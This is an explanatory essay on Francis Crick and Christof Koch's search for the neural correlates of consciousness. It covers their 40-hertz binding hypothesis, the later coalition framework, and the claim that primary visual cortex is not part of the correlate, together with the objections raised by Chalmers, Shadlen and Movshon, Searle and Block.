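# Francis Crick and Christof Koch's search for the neural correlates of consciousness

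## How Crick and Koch made consciousness a question for experiments

Consciousness, or awareness, means having experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain. From the late 1980s until Crick's death in 2004, the biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued that scientists could study consciousness by looking for the brain activity that goes with a particular experience, which they called the neural correlate of consciousness, or NCC. They worked mainly on vision and proposed three testable hypotheses. The first was that neurons firing together about 40 times a second unite the features of what we see. The second was that the first visual area of the cerebral cortex is not part of the correlate of seeing. The third was that the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex, coordinates the cortex as a whole.

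Crick had already shared a Nobel Prize for the double-helix structure of DNA when he moved from England to the Salk Institute in La Jolla, California, in 1976 and began studying the brain. He taught himself from papers on neuroanatomy, neurophysiology and perception, according to the National Library of Medicine's *From Molecular Biology to Neurobiology, 1976-2004*. Koch, forty years younger, was finishing a doctorate in Tübingen, Germany, when the two met around 1979. In 1986 he joined the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), two hours from the Salk, and they began the phone calls, visits and dinners described in Scientific American's *The Quest of Christof Koch*. In *God, Death and Francis Crick*, a story he told on stage for The Moth, Koch said they worked together for close to two decades and produced two dozen papers. Neither man had been a brain experimenter when they began.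 Crick described his job as "I read and think", according to his biographer Matthew Cobb in *My brief interview of Matthew Cobb about his new biography of Francis Crick* (2026), on the website Why Evolution Is True. In *When Looking Is Not Seeing*, a 1993 magazine article, Koch called himself a theorist whose only contact with experimental animals had been a numbered fly that escaped from a laboratory and buzzed past his computer. Later, Koch's group at Caltech, which had twenty people by 2005, ran experiments with brain scans and electrodes, while Crick read, proposed ideas and raised objections. In the Salk Institute's *Francis Harry Compton Crick 1916-2004*, Koch recalled how much Crick enjoyed playing devil's advocate.

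### Why brain scientists avoided the subject

In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), Crick and Koch found it remarkable that most work in cognitive science and neuroscience did not mention consciousness. They thought this was partly because of behaviorism, the school of psychology that admitted only stimuli and responses as evidence, and partly because most researchers saw no useful way to approach the problem.

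The behaviorists had some reason to exclude consciousness from psychology. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) recounts that psychologists of the early twentieth century invoked consciousness freely to explain whatever people did, and that followers of Darwin credited animals with human-like emotions. In 1913 John Watson responded by restricting psychology to events that an observer could record. The cognitive scientists who later displaced the behaviorists studied information processing and seldom studied conscious experience. In 1993 Koch was still joking about "the evil C-word". Scientific American reported that when he took up the subject at Caltech, before he had tenure, people repeatedly told him it was professional suicide.

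The lack of a method had more influence on what Crick and Koch did next. A psychologist who varies a system's inputs and observes its outputs treats the system as a black box, and many different mechanisms could produce the same results. Crick and Koch argued that such experiments can suggest answers but can never single one out. They had tried to map psychologists' models of the mind onto the anatomy of the brain and had not found it very useful, because the models consisted of boxes with labels such as "files" and "CPU", and nobody could say which neurons corresponded to a "CPU". They concluded that only an explanation at the level of neurons would settle the matter.

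### The plan of 1990

Crick and Koch started by observing that people are not conscious of everything their brains do. Someone who tries to recall a grandfather's first name becomes aware of the name but not of how the brain found it. They therefore thought it probable that some of the neuronal processes active at any moment correlate with consciousness and others do not, and they asked what distinguishes the two. Neuroscientists can study this question by comparing neurons, which they know how to do, without having to say what consciousness is.

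Crick and Koch also assumed, tentatively, that all forms of consciousness, including pain and seeing, share one basic mechanism or perhaps a few. If so, anyone who understood one form would largely understand the rest, so researchers could study whichever was most convenient. Otherwise, a complete account of seeing might not help explain pain. They had little more than a hunch to support this assumption. They thought that something as odd as consciousness probably has a rather special explanation, which might be easier to find than the explanation of an ordinary visual task that the brain could perform in many ways.

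Crick and Koch also declined to argue about several topics, since in their experience such arguments wasted time. They refused to define consciousness formally, because everyone has a rough idea of what the word means and a definition drawn up in ignorance would probably mislead people or exclude too much. In 1993 Koch said he could answer any definition with a counterexample involving sleepwalking, dreaming, anesthesia or zombies. The two men put off asking what consciousness is for, because it seemed odd to worry about the function of something nobody could yet describe. They treated self-consciousness as a special case and left it for later, along with volition, hypnosis and lucid dreaming. They also set aside qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red, though they hoped that finding the exact neural correlate of seeing red in a human brain might make it possible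 to argue plausibly that two people see red alike.

Crick and Koch assumed that higher mammals have some of the essential features of consciousness, and that these features do not include language. Their program needed this assumption because the events of interest happen in single neurons over fractions of a second, and researchers can seldom put electrodes into a human brain. A skeptic can challenge the assumption by pointing to blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the first visual area. People with blindsight can point fairly accurately at an object while insisting that they see nothing, so a monkey's correct responses do not prove that it sees consciously. Larry Weiskrantz, the psychologist who coined the word blindsight, called the idea that monkeys have visual experience "easy to accept, but not to prove", as LeDoux and colleagues recall. Crick and Koch later recommended experiments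 on monkeys and humans in parallel, because humans can say what they are conscious of. This helps where the two species give similar results, but it does not remove the doubt.

Vision was, they admitted, a "somewhat arbitrary personal choice", though the reasons they gave for it were good ones. The visual systems of humans and monkeys are fairly similar, which nobody could say of language. Psychologists and physiologists had already done a great deal of experimental work on seeing. And seeing something is simpler than being aware of oneself. With the field narrowed this far, four questions remained about the neurons whose activity corresponds to consciousness at a given moment:

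1. Where in the brain are they?
2. Do they belong to any particular type?
3. Is there anything special about their connections?
4. Is there anything special about the way they fire?

An electrode, a microscope or a tracer dye can help with every item on that list. Crick and Koch already had part of an answer about location. They looked mainly to the cortex, because damage to one region of it often removes one aspect of consciousness, such as the recognition of faces, and leaves the others. They thought the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, was probably not essential. The hippocampus, which people need to form new memories, also seemed inessential, because a patient who had lost it on both sides still appeared to have most aspects of consciousness. Crick and Koch proposed the 40-hertz rhythm as the manner of firing.

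Crick and Koch also needed situations in which consciousness changes but as little else as possible does. A line drawing of a cube seems to point first one way and then the other, although the light reaching the eye stays the same, so any neuron whose firing flips along with the cube is a candidate for the neural correlate of consciousness. Another method was to show a cat the same things while it was awake and while it was in deep sleep. Experimenters had tried this, mainly on the first visual area, and most neurons there had responded in broadly the same way in both states, though those in the lower layers were often much less active during sleep. A third method was to study patients and monkeys under anesthetics, though Crick and Koch noted with some surprise that doctors had no reliable test for whether a patient was unconscious. In blindsight, vision guides the hand without awareness,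 and they called it urgent to find out which pathways were responsible.

### Correlates, enabling factors and the hard problem

Crick and Koch used the phrase "neural correlates of consciousness" (NCC) in their 1990 paper without defining it. In 2003 they defined the NCC as the "minimal" set of neural events that "gives rise to a specific aspect" of a percept. A percept is what a person or animal consciously sees, hears or feels, as opposed to the stimulus that reaches the senses. Without the word "minimal", the whole brain would qualify. The words "specific aspect" allow an object's color and movement to have different correlates, and some patients with brain damage do lose color vision but keep the rest of their sight.

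The definition also excludes what Crick and Koch called enabling factors, such as the brainstem systems that keep the cortex aroused. Because a person is conscious of nothing without these systems, an older tradition had concluded that consciousness must depend on the brainstem. In 1990 Crick and Koch compared this to believing that the characteristic part of a television set is its electrical supply. A television needs power to show a picture, but the power supply doesn't determine which program is on. Crick and Koch wanted to find the activity that distinguishes seeing red from seeing green, or seeing a face from seeing a vase.

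The philosopher David Chalmers objected that finding the neural correlates of consciousness would still not explain it. At a conference on consciousness in Tucson, Arizona, in 1994, he argued that approaches like Crick and Koch's were bound to fail because they cannot explain why functions such as attention are accompanied by subjective experience, which he called the hard problem. Even a perfect list of the neurons that fire when a person smells mothballs or hears a clarinet would not explain why the firing feels like anything. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in *The Neuroscientist* that he watched Koch confront Chalmers at a reception. Chalmers had suggested that information is a basic property of the world with an inner, experiential side, so that even a thermostat is slightly conscious. Koch told him that this was untestable, and asked why he didn't just say that the Holy Ghost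 comes down and makes brains conscious.

Koch acknowledged the gap between brain activity and experience. A year earlier he had asked why electrical activity in one neuron should hurt when activity two inches away gives pleasure, and had said that such questions might never have a testable answer. In 2003 he and Crick wrote that nobody had plausibly explained how the brain could produce the experience of red, and that attacking the problem head-on looked fruitless. They proposed to find the neural correlates of consciousness first and then explain them in causal terms, and hoped that the hard problem would be clearer afterwards. Explaining them causally means establishing the order of neural events, and switching suspected neurons off and on to see whether the percept disappears and returns.

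This reply is an incomplete answer to Chalmers. If an experimenter could abolish the experience of red by silencing a group of neurons, that would show that the experience depends on them, but Chalmers could accept this and still ask why those neurons come with experience. The reply does justify finding out which neurons come with experience before trying to explain why they do. In 1990 Crick and Koch had gone further and guessed that much of the mystery might disappear once people could build machines with the same rich, fast and parallel activity as the brain, and understand them in detail. Chalmers would have no reason to accept this, since he could ask the same question about the machines.

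Koch has since moved a long way toward the other side. He took up the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system is more than the sum of its parts. Horgan thought it much like the idea Koch had mocked in Tucson, and felt "even betrayed". In 2023 Koch conceded a bet with Chalmers over how soon science would find the mechanism. In April 2026 he spoke at a symposium in Porto, which the Bial Foundation's *Consciousness* (2026) announced with the question of whether the brain produces consciousness at all. Öz (2026) reports in *What if The Brain Doesn't Create Consciousness?* that Koch now turns to analytic idealism, which holds that consciousness is a fundamental feature of reality and that the brain filters or shapes it. Koch writes in an essay he has not yet published that "nothing in science explains how three pounds of matter"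 can love, hate or dream. He traces the change to an experience alone on a beach, when the boundary between himself and the world dissolved, but he does not offer this as scientific evidence.

No laboratory result forced Koch to change his view, and the change barely affects the search for the NCC. He still accepts that injury, anesthesia and electrical stimulation can alter or abolish awareness. A brain that filtered experience would show the same correlations as a brain that produced it, so the experiments he and Crick planned cannot decide between the two views. He has given up the phrase "gives rise to" in their definition, which assumed that the brain produces experience.

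### Did they make consciousness respectable?

People who knew Crick mostly agree that he and Koch made consciousness a scientific question. Koch's doctoral adviser, in Physics Today's *Francis Harry Compton Crick*, wrote that the two had not solved consciousness but had made it "a legitimate problem for neuroscientists to tackle". A colleague at the University of California, San Diego, in Edge's *The Astonishing Francis Crick*, used the word "respectable". So did Cobb, whose 2025 biography, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Doing Someone Else's Crossword*, covers Crick's last 25 years more fully than earlier ones did. Seth, He and Hohwy (2015), in *Editorial*, which launched the journal *Neuroscience of Consciousness*, looked back on Crick and Koch's 1990 paper as the "rebirth of consciousness science as a serious enterprise".

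Much of this testimony comes from friends, some of it in obituaries, and is influenced by Crick's fame. Cobb concedes that a "Crick halo" sometimes shielded Crick's ideas from criticism, according to a review of *Crick* excerpted by Book Marks. Institutions are stronger evidence, and several appeared after 1990: the Tucson conferences from 1994, which drew hundreds of scientists and philosophers, the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, and its journal in 2015. But not all of them trace back to Crick and Koch. Speakers at Tucson covered subjects from chaos theory to Hindu metaphysics, and Koch's keynote was largely a protest against the rest of the program.

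LeDoux and colleagues make the strongest case against the usual story. They point out that leading brain scientists held conferences on consciousness from the 1950s, and that researchers such as Karl Lashley, Donald Hebb and Roger Sperry had theories of it long before 1990. They give most weight to studies of three groups of patients. The amnesiac known as H.M. could learn to draw an object while looking only at its mirror image, and amnesiacs like him had no conscious memory of acquiring such skills. In split-brain patients, surgeons had cut the fibers joining the two halves of the brain. When Michael Gazzaniga asked one of them what job he wanted, the patient said "draftsman", using the left half of his brain, which controlled speech. But his left hand, controlled by the mute right half, picked out Scrabble letters that spelled "race car driver". Weiskrantz had his blindsight patients guess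 at a stimulus and then press a key to indicate whether they had consciously seen it. In each case the researchers separated what a person could do from what the person could report, which is very nearly the comparison Crick and Koch asked for in 1990. Cobb's remark that Crick took consciousness out of the hands of the philosophers leaves out this earlier work.

Crick and Koch acknowledged that others had already proposed most of the elements of their theory, and they discussed earlier work on split brains and blindsight. They cited recent books by the psychologist Bernard Baars, who argued that consciousness makes information available throughout the brain, and by Gerald Edelman, who, like Crick, was a biologist with a Nobel Prize. They complained that most books on consciousness said little about neurons. The search for correlates of consciousness among single neurons had also begun. Nikos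 Logothetis and Jeffrey Schall had published recordings from monkeys in the 1989 paper *Neuronal correlates of subjective visual perception*, which the 1990 paper also cites.

Brain imaging makes it even harder to say how much credit Crick and Koch deserve. Seth and colleagues write that the situation "changed dramatically" when functional imaging arrived in the 1990s and researchers could observe activity in a living person's brain during different experiences. Laboratories would surely have scanned people and asked what they saw even if Crick had never taken an interest in consciousness. Crick and Koch themselves considered the method too coarse in space and time to be of much use for their problem.

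Crick and Koch's papers were important in stirring enthusiasm for the study of consciousness in mainstream psychology and neuroscience, as LeDoux and colleagues grant, although the two did not found the field and were not the first to concentrate on vision. Their four questions gave physiologists something to work on, and Crick's name on the paper made the subject safer for researchers with careers to lose, including Koch. Crick seems to have seen his part in much the same way. When asked what he still hoped to contribute, he answered, "To excite younger people to study the problem of consciousness." Cobb thinks those younger people have since lost their way, with more than 200 theories now in circulation, and told Why Evolution Is True that if Crick could come back, he would ask him what went wrong.

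## The 1990 hypothesis of 40-hertz oscillations and the theory that replaced it

A puzzle about vision known as the binding problem led Crick and Koch to the 40-hertz rhythm, their answer to the last of the four questions.

### The binding problem

Suppose a red car drives left while a green bus drives right. In the macaque monkey, neurons in a visual area called V4 respond mainly to color and shape, and neurons in another area, MT, respond mainly to motion and depth. The scene activates neurons for red and for green in V4, and neurons for leftward and for rightward motion in MT. But a green car driving left past a red bus would activate the same neurons. The brain must therefore have some other way to record that red goes with left and green with right.

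People sometimes get such combinations wrong. In an experiment described in Roelfsema's *Solving the binding problem* (2023), the psychologists Treisman and Schmidt briefly showed people a few colored letters between two digits and asked them to report the digits first. Someone who had seen a blue T and a brown R might then report a brown T, having registered the color and the shape correctly but combined them wrongly.

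Crick and Koch thought the brain could not solve the problem with a separate neuron for every possible object, because there are far too many combinations of shape, color, depth, motion and position. They accepted that the brain wires in some combinations. Genes and early development produce neurons that respond to a line and so bind the points along it, and long practice does something similar for the letters of the alphabet. The 40-hertz hypothesis was about a third kind of binding, needed for combinations that someone has never seen before, which forms quickly, dissolves again and works for almost anything.

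### From a saliency map to working memory

The process that Crick and Koch proposed begins with a saliency map, a map of the visual field on which activity marks how much each place differs from its surroundings in color, motion or depth. Koch had worked on this idea with Shimon Ullman in 1985. The places on the map compete, and attention goes to the winner, then moves on after perhaps 60 milliseconds, which is faster than the eyes can move. Signals then travel back to the areas that handle color, motion and other features, possibly through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the whole cortex. There they make the neurons responding to the selected object fire in synchrony. This synchronized firing places the object in working memory, which people also use to remember a telephone number for the few seconds it takes to dial it.

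In 1981 the theorist Christoph von der Malsburg had suggested that neurons could be marked as belonging together by firing at the same moment. At 40 hertz, one cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. The neurons for red and for leftward motion might fire at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, and those for green and for rightward motion at about 12, 37 and 62. All four groups would fire equally often, but the timing would show which color went with which motion. Crick and Koch suspected that only a few such rhythms could run at the same time without interfering, and that this might be why people can attend to so little at once. The frequency did not have to be exactly 40 hertz and could lie anywhere from 35 to 75.

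Crick and Koch added a connection between synchrony and attention and memory, and through them consciousness. They thought synchronized spikes would influence a neuron more than scattered ones, because spikes that arrive together have a larger combined effect. The link to memory was the weakest part, and they called it a "very attractive possibility, with no experimental support". In one experiment on monkeys, about 15 percent of the neurons in a high-level visual area kept firing for many seconds after the animal saw something it had to remember, but nobody knew whether that firing was rhythmic.

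People don't seem to have tunnel vision, as they would if they were aware of only the one object they were attending to. Crick and Koch therefore proposed a second form, "fleeting awareness", based on iconic memory, which holds a great deal of visual detail for half a second or less. Fleeting awareness would contain only features that the brain binds through its wiring or through long practice, and attention would select items from it for fuller processing. They admitted that it would be hard to study because it was so brief, and that it might not exist.

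### What the cats showed

Crick and Koch's best evidence came from Germany, where Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats while moving bars of light across the animals' view. Many neurons fired rhythmically, and in 1989 the group reported that neurons several millimeters apart could fire in step, with no lag on average. The most informative comparison involved two neurons about 7 millimeters apart. Their firing was more strongly correlated, at about 50 hertz, when one long bar crossed both neurons' parts of the visual field than when two shorter, separate bars did. Each neuron was responding to a moving bar in both cases, so the difference depended on whether the two neurons were responding to the same object.

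The difference was one of degree, since two separate bars that moved together still produced some synchrony, according to *More Gamma More Predictions*. *More Gamma More Predictions* also reports weaker synchrony for two bars than for one in anesthetized squirrel monkeys. Both neurons in the comparison lay in the same area and responded to the same kind of feature, so the experiment showed that synchrony could mark the parts of one contour, but not that it joins a color in V4 to a motion in MT.

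The cat experiments showed little about consciousness, because most of the cats were under light anesthesia. Crick and Koch acknowledged that nobody knew how aware the animals were, and they thought the brain might be partly conscious under some light anesthetics. The results fit the hypothesis if the cats dimly saw the bars they were shown, but if they saw nothing, synchrony can occur without awareness. Gray and others found similar oscillations in alert cats, so the anesthetic had not caused them, but knowing that a cat is awake doesn't tell researchers what it sees. The only hint from humans came from studies of hearing. A sharp click produces four to six waves about 25 milliseconds apart in scalp recordings, and some researchers claimed that these waves disappear when an anesthetic makes a patient unconscious.

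Pascal Fries and colleagues later came closer to testing the hypothesis by showing a different image to each of a cat's eyes. According to Roelfsema, neurons in V1 synchronized more strongly when they responded to the image that dominated the cat's perception.

### Objections to binding by synchrony

In *Synchrony Unbound*, Shadlen and Movshon (1999) pointed out that the hypothesis describes how the brain signals binding but not how it works out what to bind. When several arrows overlap, for example, two edges can line up and share a color but belong to different arrows. To sort them out, the brain has to use information about which surface is in front and perhaps about what arrows look like, which V1 does not have. Crick and Koch had already acknowledged the difficulty, writing that deciding which neurons must oscillate together was "probably not an easy task".

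Shadlen and Movshon also doubted that a neuron could detect the signal. If a neuron had ten inputs, each firing at random ten times a second, the chance of three more spikes arriving within 5 milliseconds of any given spike would be about 1.4 percent, so a cluster of four would be a fairly good sign that the inputs had been synchronized. But a real cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for every spike it emits. Within 5 or 10 milliseconds, nearly every spike will coincide with others by chance, and the neuron cannot distinguish these coincidences from meaningful ones. Special detectors for particular groups of inputs would not help much, because each combination would need its own detector, and synchrony was supposed to make such neurons unnecessary.

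Their paper also weakens the example of the car and the bus. V4 and MT are both laid out as maps of the visual field, so they represent red and leftward motion at the same location in that field. Shadlen and Movshon thought that this kind of binding probably has a fairly simple solution and that joining the parts of an object across space is much harder.

Gamma synchrony, which is synchrony at roughly 30 to 80 hertz, seems poorly suited to the harder task. Roelfsema, who had once written in support of the hypothesis with Singer, notes that this synchrony disappears between neurons more than a few millimeters apart, whereas the head and legs of a giraffe in a picture can activate neurons in human V1 that are centimeters apart. He also describes a direct test in which monkeys had to trace one curve from a fixation point to the red circle at its end and ignore a second curve. Neurons in V1 showed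 no gamma synchrony. They showed a weak, slower synchrony, but it was just as strong between neurons responding to different curves as between neurons responding to the same one, and one monkey did not show it at all. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) reports that in MT, synchrony between spikes depended little on whether features formed a group. Changes in field potentials, the summed electrical activity around an electrode, were larger but too unreliable to signal grouping.

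Roelfsema thinks the brain binds features by raising firing rates. Neurons that respond to the attended object all fire faster, and the increase spreads from one part of the object to the next. This scheme cannot label several objects at once, which synchrony could do in principle. But Crick and Koch proposed that attention binds one object at a time, so they could have adopted this scheme with little loss to their theory of awareness.

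The hypothesis still has defenders. In *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* (2021), Singer cites experiments in which two overlapping contours moved in different directions. The neurons split into two groups and synchronized only with others in their own group, which is the labeling the theory calls for. In *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli* (2026), Karimian, Roberts and colleagues derive a prediction from one of the objections. Neighboring groups of neurons synchronize more easily when they are close together and have similar rhythms, and contrast affects the rhythm. So if synchrony groups the parts of an image, people should find a figure harder to see when its elements are farther apart or vary more in contrast. This was true of eight people who had to find a rectangle in a texture. An increase of one standard deviation in contrast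 variation cut the odds of a correct answer by 44 percent, and the same increase in spacing cut them by 23 percent. However, the researchers inferred the synchrony from a computer model and recorded no brain activity. Differences in the model's firing rates also tracked accuracy, though less closely. At most, the result supports grouping by synchrony among neighbors in early visual cortex.

Natural vision is a further difficulty. In *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination*, Besosa, Qin and colleagues (2026) observe that much of the original evidence came from anesthetized animals and artificial patterns, and that gamma synchrony is often weak, intermittent or absent when awake animals look at natural scenes. People presumably still see whole objects in such scenes.

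### Gamma activity and awareness

Gamma activity accompanies consciousness to some extent, even if synchrony doesn't bind features. Earlier studies found more gamma activity when people saw a stimulus than when they failed to see it, according to *Theta phase coherence in visual mismatch responses involved in access processing* (2023). *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* (2022) puts strong gamma activity at about 200 to 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, when awareness seems to take effect, and notes that the link is clearest when people attend to the stimulus.

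People usually attend to what they see and then report it, so seeing, attending or reporting could produce the extra gamma activity. Conscious vision has also been linked to slower brain waves. Theta waves are stronger the more clearly people say they saw something. Electrodes inside the human brain have picked up more long-range coordination in the beta band, which lies below gamma, when a stimulus was visible than when another image masked it. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026) cautions that these studies did not separate seeing from reporting. The evidence suggests that gamma activity often accompanies conscious vision, but it doesn't support a special role for 40 hertz.

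### The retreat of 2003

Crick and Koch had given up the strong form of their hypothesis before much of this evidence existed. In 2003 they wrote that they no longer thought synchronized firing was sufficient for the neural correlate of consciousness. They suggested instead that it helps a newly forming group of neurons outcompete other groups. Once a group has succeeded, it may be able to do without synchrony for a time.

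They also thought there might be no synchrony when there is little competition, such as when an animal sees a single bar in an otherwise empty field. This fits poorly with the cat experiments, in which a single long bar produced the strongest synchrony.

Koch described the retreat differently in the last chapter of his 2004 book, which the Caltech magazine Engineering & Science printed, saying that he and Crick no longer believed 40-hertz oscillations were necessary for consciousness. In the new account, synchrony is neither necessary nor sufficient, because it can help a group of neurons that goes on to lose the competition, and a group that has won can do without it. Koch also wrote that the community was still "deeply divided", with journals publishing evidence for the importance of oscillations in one issue and dismissals of the idea in the next.

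### Competing coalitions

In the theory that replaced the 40-hertz hypothesis, the cortex works through coalitions, temporary groups of neurons that support one another's activity and compete with other groups. The winning coalition stays active for a while and embodies what the person is conscious of. Crick and Koch compared this competition to an election, in which unconscious processing corresponds to the primaries and attention to the journalists and pollsters who bias the result by pushing some issues forward.

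On this view, red and leftward motion are seen as features of one object because their neurons belong to the same coalition. Two objects can both reach consciousness if their coalitions share no very active parts; otherwise, attention must select one. Crick and Koch thought this largely solved the binding problem. But Shadlen and Movshon's objection still applies, because the theory doesn't explain how the neurons for red join the coalition with the neurons for leftward motion rather than the one with the neurons for rightward motion.

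A coalition consists of essential nodes, each of which the brain needs for one aspect of a percept. A node has to represent its feature explicitly, meaning that a small set of neurons detects the feature without much further processing. Crick and Koch's test for this was whether a network with a single layer of artificial neurons could detect the feature from the neurons' activity. Such a network could reliably tell whether a face was present from activity in the relevant part of the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, but not from activity in the retina, although all the information is there. The best evidence for nodes is that brain damage can remove a single aspect of vision, such as the ability to see motion. But a node is not conscious by itself. If its output connections were inactive, its neurons could fire as usual and have little effect.

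Activity at a node has to cross a threshold before the feature becomes conscious, and it then stays above the threshold for a time. Crick and Koch therefore guessed that conscious vision is a series of snapshots of irregular length, with motion "painted" on each one. A single snapshot can contain motion because a steady rate of firing in the right neurons can represent a steady movement. Acceleration would show up only as a difference between successive snapshots, and people are indeed poor at seeing it.

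Much behavior bypasses this system. Crick and Koch used the term "zombie modes" for fast, stereotyped responses that the cortex carries out without consciousness, such as shaping the hand to grasp a glass. An animal would need a huge number of such responses to cover every situation, so they supposed evolution had added a slower, conscious system to deal with the unexpected and to plan. They also thought the front of the brain, which does the planning, in effect looks at the sensory areas at the back, and may itself be largely unconscious.

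Their last idea was about what makes neural firing mean something to the brain that produces it. The neurons of the winning coalition influence many neurons outside it, which Crick and Koch called the penumbra. When someone sees a hammer, the penumbra includes past associations with hammers, expectations about what a hammer will do and possible plans for hammering. The penumbra is not conscious, though parts of it can become conscious as the coalition shifts.

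The 2003 framework covers far more than the 1990 hypothesis and is harder to refute. Researchers can check for a 40-hertz rhythm with an electrode, but in the framework Crick and Koch didn't say what kind of activity has to cross the threshold. The possibilities they listed were a sustained high firing rate, synchrony, bursts, and the firing of special cells that project to the front of the brain. They wanted to watch coalitions compete by recording from a thousand or more places in a monkey's cortex at once, but in 2004 the best methods could follow only about a hundred neurons. They did not claim to have a finished theory, and said a good framework would turn out largely correct but wrong in some details.

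### The Quest for Consciousness

In *The quest for consciousness*, Koch (2004) expanded the framework into a 429-page book. It moves from single neurons through the visual areas to attention, memory, sleepwalking, split brains and the timing of perception, and sets out the framework in chapter 19. The final chapter is a fictional interview in which the interviewer repeatedly catches Koch out. Koch wrote the book alone but often uses phrases such as "Francis and I think".

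Koch was more specific than the 2003 account about where to look, placing the correlate of conscious vision in coalitions in and around the inferior temporal cortex, supported by feedback from the front of the brain. He also proposed a practical test for consciousness in animals, babies and patients who cannot speak. Unconscious "zombie modes" deal only with the immediate present, so an experimenter can make the subject wait a few seconds before responding or hold back an instinctive response. Koch argued that a creature that manages this without much training must be using the planning system that goes with consciousness in humans. His laboratory was developing a version for mice. He didn't think the test would necessarily work on machines, because he inferred consciousness in animals partly from their evolutionary kinship with people.

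The invented interviewer rightly objects that the test is hardly rigorous. Crick and Koch had themselves said in 1990 that people can remember a task well enough without being vividly conscious of it all the time. If so, an animal could remember the task through the delay without being conscious the whole time.

Reviewers admired the book. *A Review of Christof Koch's The Quest for Consciousness* (Martinez-Conde, 2004) praised Koch for pointing out conflicting evidence and revising his old views. Martinez-Conde, a neurophysiologist, was a sympathetic reader because Crick and Koch's work had helped draw her into the field, and she assigned the book to her students. But she saw a gap in Koch's claim that consciousness requires feedback from higher areas to push neurons past their threshold. She asked why a strong enough signal from the eyes, or an electric current, could not do this without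 feedback.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle, writing in The New York Review of Books in January 2005, called it the best book on consciousness by a neuroscientist that he had seen in some years. But he thought it absurd to say that people are never conscious of their own decisions, since he had consciously decided to review the book. He also doubted that snapshots could produce the experience of motion as the frames of a film do, because a film's frames exist on the screen, outside anyone's experience. Crick and Koch had a partial answer, which was that their snapshots already contain motion, so the viewer doesn't have to construct it from still images.

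Searle's main objection was to the whole strategy. He argued that Koch treats consciousness as a set of building blocks, such as the sight of red and the taste of coffee, and hopes that explaining one will explain the rest. But every subject in these experiments is already conscious. Someone who wakes in a dark, silent room is fully conscious while perceiving almost nothing, and turning on the light only modifies a field of experience that is already there. Searle thought researchers should find out how the brain creates that field. He added that if Koch were right, it should be possible to produce the correlate of red in an unconscious person, who would experience a flash of red and then lapse back into unconsciousness.

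The book offers a possible reply, since Koch defined the correlate as sufficient only when enabling factors, such as adequate blood flow, are in place. An unconscious person may lack some of these, so Koch's view does not predict the flash of red. Searle knew of this answer but thought it inadequate because Koch had not considered that the conscious field might itself be an enabling factor. The magazine lists only one letter in response to the review, from Stevan Harnad.

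Koch could have said that the person in the dark room has thoughts and feels the weight of the blankets, that each of these has its own coalition, and that the "field" is just the coalitions active at the time. The two views would then differ about a brain that was awake and had every enabling factor but in which no coalition had won. On the coalition view, such a person would be conscious of nothing, while Searle would expect a bare field of consciousness to remain. Searle thought the dispute was for further research to settle. Crick and Koch had built their program on experiments that change what an already conscious subject sees, and such experiments cannot settle it.

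## The search for visual neurons that follow what is seen

Experiments that change what a conscious subject sees can still help answer the first of Crick and Koch's four questions, where in the brain the relevant neurons are. In *Are we aware of neural activity in primary visual cortex?* (1995), Crick and Koch proposed that these neurons are not in the primary visual cortex (V1), and noted that most people assumed the opposite.

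### An argument from anatomy

In 1990 Crick and Koch had put off asking what consciousness is for. By 1995 they thought that visual consciousness gives the parts of the brain that plan voluntary actions an interpretation of the scene. Because planning depends on the front of the cortex, they concluded that people can be directly aware of activity in a visual area only if that area sends signals straight to the front. Anatomists knew of no such connection from V1 in the macaque monkey, and Crick and Koch tentatively assumed that humans lack one too. If so, V1 is not part of the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC).

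The word "directly" matters because signals from V1 do reach the front of the brain through other visual areas. Signals from the retina do too, and hardly anyone thinks the correlate of seeing is in the eye. Crick, Koch and colleagues (2004), in *Consciousness and Neurosurgery*, list several ways the retina's activity differs from what people see. For example, each retina has a blind spot and lacks receptors for short wavelengths of light at its center, but people notice neither gap.

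Crick and Koch thought people needed V1 to see normally. In *Consciousness and Neuroscience* (1998), they hypothesized that no neuron in V1 has firing that directly correlates with what we see, but wrote that V1 activity "may be necessary for vivid and veridical visual consciousness". The hypothesis is therefore compatible with blindsight.

They also had evidence from perception. Neurons in V1 seem to respond to stripes too fine for people to make out. These neurons also seem to respond to the wavelengths that reach the eye, whereas people see a surface as having about the same color in sunlight and lamplight.

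### Block's objection

The neuroscientist Daniel Pollen saw no reason why neurons involved in perceiving should have to communicate directly with those involved in deciding. The philosopher Ned Block turned this worry into a dilemma in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (1996). He distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for the direct control of reasoning, speech and action. One might occur without the other. Someone who notices a refrigerator's hum only when it stops may feel that they had been hearing it all along. Perhaps they did experience the hum but paid it too little attention to mention it or act on it.

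Block argued that if Crick and Koch meant access consciousness, their argument was trivial, since information in an area with no direct route to the planning areas cannot directly control planning. If they meant experience, their conclusion did not follow, because people might experience activity that reaches the planning areas only indirectly. Crick and Koch had suggested that visual consciousness consists of activity reverberating between the thalamus and the lower layers of the visual cortex, but had not shown that V1 lacks such activity.

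Crick and Koch also wrote that they knew of nobody who had lost the entire prefrontal and premotor cortex on both sides and could still see. Block answered that such a patient might have visual experiences but be unable to use or report them.

Block nevertheless accepted the conclusion about V1 because of the evidence from color and fine stripes. To do so, he had to assume that people are not wildly wrong about their own experience. Koch told him that this was close to what he and Crick had in mind. They still disagreed on the other point, since Koch was inclined to include both the frontal lobes and the visual circuits in the correlate of experience. Block compared this to the mistake of seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence who used one concept for both heat and temperature. He later argued, in *Two neural correlates of consciousness*, that experience and access have separate correlates.

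By 2003 Crick and Koch listed projection to the front of the brain only as a condition that might be necessary. They were right to weaken the claim, because the anatomical argument depends on a premise about what experience requires, which cannot be established from anatomy. Recordings from neurons can test the conclusion without that premise.

### Binocular rivalry in monkeys

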